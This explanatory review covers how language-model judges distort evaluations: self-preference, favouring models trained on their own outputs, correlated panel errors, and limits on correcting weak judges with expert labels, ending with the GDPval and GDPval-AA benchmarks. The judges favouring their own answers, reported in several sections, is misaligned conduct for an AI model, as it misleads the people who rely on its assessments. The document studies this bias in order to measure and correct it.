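*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. It divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks where tests determine whether the code works, GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 judges, at 97%. It also had by far the highest ratio, 20.15, compared with 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

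GPT-5's code may contain subtler faults that any judge would find harder to spot. Consistent with this, OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B overlooked GPT-5's failures more often than its own. To account for this difficulty, the researchers grouped answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest. Subtle faults therefore explain some of the ratio but probably not most of it.

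On HealthBench, which checks chatbots' medical answers against criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. That difference could change the ranking of closely matched models. Self-preference was greater for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It also depended on the judge, as Llama and Claude models showed none on this test.

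The study also asked nine open-weight judges which answers they had written. On LiveCodeBench, their ratio was 1.88 for answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own answers that they didn't recognise. This fits the 2024 finding that recognition and self-preference are correlated, but a judge can also favour text whose origin it can't identify.

### Relatives and students

A judge may favour models from the same company, or models that learned from its output. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of the existing model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three original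 models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The study's score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table shows results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

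| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. The scores between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were only −0.1% and 1.7%, perhaps because the two models' styles are more alike. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher and was smaller on mathematics than on writing.

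The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their students' work. Shown one answer at a time, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The students' styles were detectable, though, since a small trained program matched answers to the correct one of three students 82.4% of the time. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges evidently favour a familiar style even when they can't identify its source.

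The same bias may have contributed to the high score GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B in 2023. Li and colleagues count Vicuna among the models trained on output from GPT-4's family, so some of its lead over the base LLaMA model may have come from a style it shared with GPT-4.

### Choosing a judge from outside

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. This rules out self-preference and bias towards models from the same company, but not bias towards models trained on the judge's outputs, because most developers don't disclose their training data. It may also mean giving up the most accurate judge, which for code would have been GPT-5.

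A mixed panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. In the rubric study, the researchers took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's answers was 4.18, compared with 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", the changes were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 still had a vote on its own answers, and judges can share errors that voting doesn't remove.

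The paper advises putting accuracy ahead of a variety of model families when choosing judges for the panel. But its statistical analysis used the judges' individual ratios, not the panel's verdicts, and more accurate judges had higher ratios, so it doesn't show which panels reduce bias most. A panel that excludes the competing models and their known relatives is safer when enough good judges are available.

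### Changing how the judge decides

Judging one criterion at a time also seems to help. On IFEval, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found clearly more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion. The pairwise test left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so the finding may not apply to frontier judges.

Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise format but told the judge to decide which answer was better on each of five qualities before choosing a winner. They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. That average covers only four models and is pulled up by LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9%. The other three fell by an average of between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. The paper describes a majority vote over the five decisions, but its printed prompt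 tells the judge to output only one letter, so a researcher couldn't check whether the judge had made all five. The prompt is easy to try, and the judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate when it reasoned, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked judges to reason step by step.

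Li and colleagues compared several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, each including an answer from one of GPT-4's student models. Without a remedy, GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. This gap was 18.3 points with a revised prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only estimating the bias from a separate set of examples and adjusting the verdicts for it reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points.

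If the only good judges are the models being compared, both should judge the same pairs of answers, and the researcher should publish their verdicts separately. Suppose model X picks its own answers 62% of the time, while model Y picks X's answers 48% of the time. The quality of the answers can't explain the 14-point gap, because both judges saw the same texts. The average of 55% would be a fair estimate only if X and Y were equally biased towards themselves, and self-preference seems to vary too much between models to assume that. A third judge, unrelated to either model, could help show which of the two is further off.

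## Judging models that are as good as the judge

A judge that doesn't favour particular models or long answers can still make mistakes, because the models it compares can answer questions that it can't. This is most likely with the newest models, since the best available judge is usually an older model or one of the models being compared. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how badly such a judge can distort a ranking and how much of the distortion a few expert labels can correct.

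### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by answering each one itself and giving a model a point when their answers match. The judge is right on 80 of them. Models X and Y are both right on those 80, but Y also gets most of the other 20 right.

| Model | On the 80 questions the judge gets right | On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong | True score | Judge's score |
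|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 right | 5 right, 15 wrong | 85% | 80 + 15 = 95% |
| Y | 80 right | 15 right, 5 wrong | 95% | 80 + 5 = 85% |

On the last 20 questions, the judge gives a point for each wrong answer and none for a right one. A model's score is the judge's accuracy plus the model's own error rate, so every improvement in the model lowers its score.

The ranking reverses completely only if two conditions hold. First, the questions must have only two possible answers. With four options, a model and a judge can choose different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly marks the model wrong. Second, the models must be right on every question the judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which better classifiers came close to meeting this second condition. When they had Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, grade the ten best models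 of July 2024, the ranking changed a great deal but didn't reverse.

The kind of errors a judge makes affects the ranking more than the number of errors. In another of their tests, a simulated judge was right only 60% of the time but chose its wrong answers at random, and the MMLU ranking stayed almost the same. Errors distort the ranking when the judge shares them with some models but not others.

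### What an agreement rate guarantees

A judge can agree with experts on most answers, which researchers often cite in its defense, and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 90% of each model's answers, and that model X actually succeeds on 60% of questions and model Y on 79%. If all the judge's errors on X are undeserved passes and all its errors on Y are undeserved failures, X scores 70% and Y scores 69%, so the judge ranks X first even though Y is actually 19 points better.

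Each score can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, so the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. In general, for an agreement rate of *r*, the gap must be more than 2(1 − *r*). To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would have to agree with the experts more than 99% of the time. This is the worst case, and most judges will do better, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular judge has.

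The same arithmetic applies when a judge compares two models directly. With 90% agreement, a true win rate of 60% could come out anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the better model is guaranteed to come out ahead only if its true lead is more than 70 Elo points. At 96% agreement, about the best result on JudgeBench, the lead must be more than 28 points. The first and tenth models on Arena in mid-November 2026 were 26 points apart.

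### Correcting the judge with a few expert labels

If experts label a small random sample of the comparisons, the researcher can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. For question *i*, let *s*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the experts prefer X's answer and 0 if they prefer Y's, and let *s̃*<sub>i</sub> be the judge's verdict in the same form. The judge alone compares *N* pairs, and both the judge and the experts compare another *n*. The corrected win rate is

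$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is X's win rate according to the judge, and the second is the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. On average, the judge's verdicts cancel out, leaving the experts' win rate, however biased the judge is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

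In an invented example, experts and judge both compare 200 pairs:

| | Judge picks X | Judge picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pick X | 101 | 9 |
| Experts pick Y | 21 | 69 |

Out of 200 pairs, the experts pick X 110 times (55%) and the judge picks X 122 times (61%), so the judge overstates X's win rate by 6 points. If the judge then picks X in 62% of another 10,000 pairs, subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

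The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 200 pairs. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

With 10,000 verdicts, the first part is close to zero. The second is small when the judge and the experts mostly agree. In the example, they agree on 85% of pairs, and combining the 200 expert labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate as precise as about 330 expert labels would give alone.

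With a poor judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the labels alone. The remedy is to take a weighted average of the two, giving the corrected estimate a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, \tilde{s})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}$$

In the example λ is 0.70, the final estimate is 55.7%, and the 200 labels become worth about 380.

Buying more verdicts hardly raises that figure. They measure the judge's opinion ever more exactly, but information about its bias still comes only from the labels. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', the labels are worth at most

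$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

times their number, even with unlimited verdicts. In the example *ρ*² is 0.49, so 200 labels can never be worth more than about 390. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better from the same labels and verdicts.

### Why the saving stops at half

When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

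If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 95 of those answers correctly, the judge is most useful when it catches all five of the model's errors and wrongly rejects five correct answers. Half of the ten answers it rejects are then correct. The judge has narrowed the search for errors, but experts still have to find out what share of its rejections are right. In this case, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as informative as 190 expert labels alone. As the accuracy of both the judge and the model approaches 100%, this maximum gain approaches a factor of two.

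The theorem has exact conditions:

- Each answer or comparison counts as a success or a failure, with nothing in between.
- The judge's agreement with the truth on this model's answers is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score.
- The labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of items that the judge grades alone.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the scores, ignoring what each question is about.

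The limit is 2/*ε*, where *ε* is the number of errors the judge makes for each error by the model, so it rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many errors as the model. In the case that produced the reversal, where the judge passes every wrong answer, the limit is only 1.125.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. Suppose a judge approves a random 95% of the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time. It will agree with the truth on 90.5% of them and report the correct overall score, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. A researcher who doesn't already know that the judge is unbiased would need as many labels to measure the model's accuracy as they would without the judge.

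### The limit in experiments

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key with the judge's own choices and calculated the largest possible multiplier for models from 2024. It stayed below two, and often far below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. When they used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each option instead of its single choice, the multiplier rose a little. It just passed two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

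Researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with the majority of expert votes and calculated a multiplier for each of six models. Some multipliers were close to two, but none reached it.

The factor-of-two theorem doesn't explain the MT-Bench result well, though. In a pairwise comparison, a model's "true score" is its win rate. Two well-matched models each win about half the time, and any useful judge agrees with experts more often than that, so the second condition fails. The general limit of 1/(1 − *ρ*²) still holds. If the models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, *ρ* is twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives these values:

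| Judge's agreement with experts | 100 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |

GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a multiplier of 1.96, which is consistent with the experiment. For closely matched models, its agreement was only about 70%, which adds less than a fifth to the value of the labels. A judge with 95% agreement could save far more than half of the labels. Current judges reach that level on some pairs that have an answer key, but experts agree with each other much less often on questions like the diary question.

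### Assuming something about the judge's errors

The limit applies to unbiased methods, so a researcher can try to avoid it by accepting some bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, where they estimate how often a model fails, for example by writing something unsafe. They first use the labelled sample to work out a plausible range for how often the judge catches a real failure, and another for how often it marks an acceptable answer as a failure. They then look for the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping both of the judge's rates within their ranges.

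The method rules out implausible explanations of the data, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it slightly. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

They also calculated what a researcher would gain by knowing the judge's error rates exactly. The value of the labels would then be multiplied by

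$$1 + \frac{N}{n}\,\rho^2$$

which has no ceiling. With 200 labels, 10,000 verdicts and a *ρ*² of 0.49, the labels would be worth about 5,100. Most of the need for labels therefore comes from not knowing how the judge errs. It would be tempting to measure the error rates once, on an older model, and reuse them. But a judge may miss a stronger model's subtler mistakes more often, and the resulting bias would remain however many verdicts the researcher added.

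### When checking is easier than answering

The factor of two also depends on the assumption that grading is about as hard as answering. In the MMLU experiment this was true by design, because the judge graded by answering the questions itself. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than answering.

A judge without a reference answer may be in much the same position as the MMLU judge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as one that works out its own answer and compares it with the answer it is grading, so it can grade only what it can solve. The paper limits this model to questions with a single answer and no rubric or outside evidence. It also excludes cases where an easy local check is enough, such as checking the units or one step of a proof.

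Small judges can struggle to grade hard calculations without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) collected 4,530 answers to 755 questions about a type of solar cell. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. One judge with the answer key marked 20.1% as correct. Without the key, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

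Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* by changing only the checker. Two or three small models answered each mathematics or science problem four times, which gave 2,918 groups of four answers. When the answers in a group disagreed, a checker examined the reasoning behind each one and could overrule the majority. Using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points on three sets of problems. When the small models checked their own answers under the same instructions, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

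For the small models, then, checking was not easy enough to make up for their weakness at solving. But they were also reviewing their own reasoning, and they approved it far more often than the stronger checker did. An equally capable model from another company might not miss the same errors. The experiment didn't test that case, which is the closest to a comparison of frontier models.

The stronger checker also had an advantage, because half of the problems were altered versions of the originals, and the researchers had kept only the altered ones that this model could solve. On the originals, which weren't filtered this way, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. It also did better when it reasoned freely than when it filled in the researchers' detailed form, by as much as 9.2 points on one set, so its ability evidently mattered more than the checking procedure.

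### Replacing the judge

The obvious response to a weak judge is to use a newer or larger one. Yang and colleagues, who also ran the padding test on LLMBar, studied how much this helps in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026). They tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Each judge graded the same answers from four datasets. These include PandaLM, which covers a wide range of instructions; the Arena set, which is a sample of real votes; and Judge's Verdict, which has single answers to technical questions, graded on three levels.

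| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The researchers tested 18 single steps along the two paths, such as the step from one MiniMax release to the next. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B showed a clear gain, and only on LLMBar and Arena. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it, and consecutive releases differed by at most 2.2 points in pairwise accuracy.

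The later releases may have brought improvements too small for these tests to detect, especially on LLMBar, which has 419 pairs. Still, the results show that a newer version number is poor evidence of a better judge, and that the best judge for one kind of question may not be the best for another. Stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, with the newest MiniMax release at 14.7%.

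A new judge can also change a model's score even when the model's answers haven't changed. If model X won 55% of comparisons under last year's judge and model Y wins 58% under this year's, the difference may come entirely from the change of judge. Evaluators can address this by keeping the old answers and having the new judge regrade them.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

If no single judge is good enough, several might be, since a majority can outvote one judge's mistakes but not those that all the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much judges' mistakes overlap, using nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human raters supplied the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for repeated verdicts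 on one question, nine judges are then worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. The first five judges already supply about 2.0 of these, and an endless supply of similar judges would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached a majority accuracy of 72.0%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. On two further datasets the panel scored lower than its best member, with 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

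People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench's answer pairs.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are highly correlated. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts by a Qwen3 model on LLMBar, which makes five verdicts worth barely more than one. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlations were lower for the MiniMax models, at about 0.7. Panels of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

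Letting judges debate seemed to help more, but it was no more accurate than using the stronger judge alone. When Qwen3 4B debated with GLM-5.1, their final verdicts were right 89.7% of the time, up 24 points from the first round. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened.

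Shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In the reversed ranking, the weaker model scored higher because it shared more of the judge's errors. A panel of judges with those same errors would produce the same reversal with a larger majority.

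### Letting models attack each other's answers

A researcher can ask another model to point to a specific mistake in a long answer instead of asking a judge whether the whole answer is right. Someone who couldn't have written or fully checked a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a test called critique-resilient benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct if no critic can show a specific error in it.

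The test runs in five steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models attack both. If any attack succeeds, because the question is faulty or the author's answer is wrong, the question is dropped.
3. Each of the other models answers the surviving question.
4. The author either accepts an answer or attacks it by naming a specific error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. The two models can then debate the claim for up to five turns each.
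5. Models not involved in the dispute vote on the claim. If they aren't unanimous, a person decides whether the alleged error is real.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into rankings. It treats each answer as a contest between the answering model and the question, so it can estimate how hard each question is without difficulty labels.

Marro and colleagues ran the test with eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model. In 1,897 of these pairings, the question survived the second step. The models accepted 1,201 answers to their own questions and attacked about 620. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 attacks and rejected 10, and 44 went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics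 or computer science. Including disputes about questions and preliminary experiments, people settled 186 claims in about 90 hours.

The four newest models finished close together at the top and GPT-3.5 finished last. The ranking's correlations with results from three mathematics competitions were 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. In those competitions, the top four of the eight models scored between 82% and 98%, and the others scored below 28%. Almost any sensible test would separate these two groups, so the correlations, though encouraging, are weak evidence that this test can rank frontier models against each other.

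To test whether the method would still work once people can't follow the disputes, the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking hardly changed, even when GPT-3.5 adjudicated. However, people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, so even a poor replacement could have done little to change the ranking.

A comparison with GPT-5.4, a stronger model whose judgments the researchers treated as correct, gives better evidence that criticism is easier than answering. GPT-5.4 judged between 16% and 99% of each model's answers correct, but agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 15.7% of answers and 95.3% of critiques. GPT-3.5 may have had easier answers to critique than the other models did, since each model critiques answers to questions it wrote and only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44 questions survived. A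 single agreement rate also doesn't show how many errors a critic missed.

An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong, because the criticism may have missed its errors. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 found 160 in which the answers contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The contradiction rate was at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. This check can't find errors that both answers share, which would be more likely if the models' mistakes were correlated.

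### Why the method suits mathematics better than advice

In mathematics, one counterexample can prove an answer wrong, whatever its other merits, and people who understand the counterexample will agree. Marro and colleagues limit the method to fields where wrong answers contain errors that are just as decisive and that people can agree on. They warn against applying it to ethical reasoning or policy analysis, where it may not work.

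Some errors in practical advice can be checked. If an answer to the hospital question gives the wrong dose of a painkiller, a critic can point to the line and a nurse can confirm the mistake. But the long guide that mentions the stairs only near the end may contain no false sentences. Its fault is poor emphasis, and how serious that is depends on the whole answer and on the family. A model could also leave critics no errors to find by writing only "ask the ward", which is true but not very helpful.

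With the diary question, readers can disagree even about what counts as an error. A critic might object that an answer ignores the living people the father wrote about. Some readers will find that omission serious, while others will think the father's own wishes settle the matter, and no counterexample can show who is right. Two good answers to either question would probably both survive criticism, and the researcher would still have to ask which is better. For such questions, the method is more useful as a first step, in which models look for factual errors and people confirm them before anyone compares the answers.

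## Comparing models on practical usefulness

A valid test of usefulness predicts whether an answer will help the person who acts on it. For the hospital question, researchers would need many families and several weeks to find out what happened after Friday, so they usually ask people or models to judge the answer itself.

The value of such a judgment depends on the tasks and the graders. Tasks from real work contain awkward details that invented ones lack, such as a missing document or a client who wants two incompatible things. People who would use the result notice faults that outsiders miss. A discharge nurse, for example, would quickly see that a plan doesn't say whom to call about the stairs in the patient's home. It also helps if the better answer has a consequence that readers can check, such as hours saved or a client's willingness to pay.

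### Experts compare finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *GDPval*, a test based on the work of paid professionals. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and reviewers checked each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

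Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the benchmark's tasks. An audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan that venues can use to set up before the band arrives. The drummer's loudspeaker must be at the ten o'clock position, and the numbers in the equipment lists must match the drawing. A stage crew could tell fairly quickly whether the plan works.

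To compare a model with a professional, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks the unlabelled pieces of work and explains the ranking. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because Grok's work sometimes included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Each model did each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

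In the original *GDPval* results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share for any model. Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports about 74% for the best model in its updated results.

A win rate doesn't show how much harm a loss would do. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

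The researchers also estimated a more practical consequence, the time a professional would save. Suppose the professional has the model try the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the professional's own working time and *w* is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. The professional works 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone is 90 times as fast as a person. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would lose time.

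This estimate is pessimistic because it treats all work that doesn't beat the professional's as useless, when much of it was acceptable. But it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which makes it optimistic in that respect.

### How closely an automated grader matched the experts

Because expert grading is expensive, the team also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Identical verdicts count as full agreement, and a tie from one grader and a win from the other count as half.

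The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because under this measure two graders who gave verdicts at random, but with the same frequencies, would agree at least 50% of the time. Experts therefore beat chance by at most 21 points and the automated grader by at most 16, about three quarters as much.

The grader agreed with experts least when judging strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. Strong models' work is also harder to tell from a professional's, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when the grader judged other companies' models, it agreed with experts almost as much as they agreed with each other. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, and they still recommend using human experts for grading.

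### GDPval-AA puts judges in the experts' place

Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA test reuses the 220 public tasks, but compares models with each other and uses other models as judges. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model can run code and search the web, and has up to 250 turns to produce its files. A judge then receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random.

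The first version, launched in January 2026, used a single judge, first Gemini 3 Pro and later Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June the company replaced that judge with a panel of three models. Since September the panel has consisted of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For each comparison, the program draws one of the panel's three judges, and that judge alone decides the result. This reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards its own company's models but doesn't remove it. For example, if Claude Opus 5 raised the win rate of other Claude models by six points in the comparisons it judged, their overall win rate would rise by about two. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video, so those tasks still have only one judge.

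The present version, 2.1, calculates scores with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form,

$$P(\text{judge picks } i \text{ over } j) = \eta\,p_{ij} + (1 - \eta)(1 - p_{ij})$$

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability and *η* is the judge's quality, from 0.5 for coin-tossing to 1 for perfect reliability. If *η* is 0.9, an observed win rate of 60% implies a true one of 62.5%, and the lead grows from 70 to 89 Elo points. Artificial Analysis estimates this quality from past GDPval-AA judgments. A judge can therefore look reliable because its verdicts fit the common ranking, even if experts would disagree with that ranking.

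In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

There is little evidence that these scores match expert opinion. The methodology reports that the company tested its checker for exam answers against human judgment, but gives no such result for the GDPval-AA panel. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* says the company tested its first judge for self-preference, but that judge is no longer in use. OpenAI's 66% agreement rate comes from an older grader that compared models with people, so it is only a rough guide. Expert verdicts on 200 of the panel's comparisons would be enough for a first estimate of the panel's bias, and would cost about $17,000 at $86 each.

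### Mollick's objection

When the panel version came out in June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, questioned the value of the results. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that he objected to AI models judging other AI models on publicly available questions. He also found it unclear how Artificial Analysis had established the human score, which that version fixed at 1,000.

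The launch figures partly support the second objection. In its June announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1,818, which is 818 points above human work. With that lead, the judges should prefer Fable 5's work to a professional's about 99% of the time. But in OpenAI's updated results, human experts preferred the best model's work, or called a tie, only about 74% of the time. Fable 5 is a newer model, so some of the difference may be real progress. The judges may also miss faults that experts notice, and a small error in placing human work on the scale would affect every comparison between a model and human work.

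Later changes by Artificial Analysis address part of the criticism. In September, the company doubled the weight of private test material in its overall Intelligence Index to 40% to make the index harder to game, though its announcement doesn't mention Mollick (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month, it stopped using human work as the fixed point of the GDPval-AA scale and set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 instead. In October, it dropped GDPval-AA from the index, though it still publishes the ranking.

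The new fixed point removes the unclear human score, but it also removes the comparison with people. A score of 1,866 now means only that the judges rated a model above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because the scale has changed, the score can't be compared with Fable 5's 1,818 in June.

### AA-Briefcase separates facts from polish

GDPval-AA gives one verdict on each pair of submissions, so a reader can't tell whether a model won because its figures were right or because its slides looked better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a newer test that judges these qualities separately. It has 91 private tasks from four business projects, each lasting several weeks and involving large numbers of emails, spreadsheets and other files. The judges assess each submission in three ways:

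- A rubric checks, item by item, whether the model followed its instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions.
- A pairwise comparison asks which of two models' submissions has the deeper and better-supported analysis.
- Another pairwise comparison asks which submission looks more professional.

The rubric judge is given the finished work but not the source files, and is instructed not to fail an item merely because it can't open a cited source. It can therefore catch a wrong figure if the rubric gives the right one, but it will probably miss a figure that the model misread if the rubric doesn't cover it.

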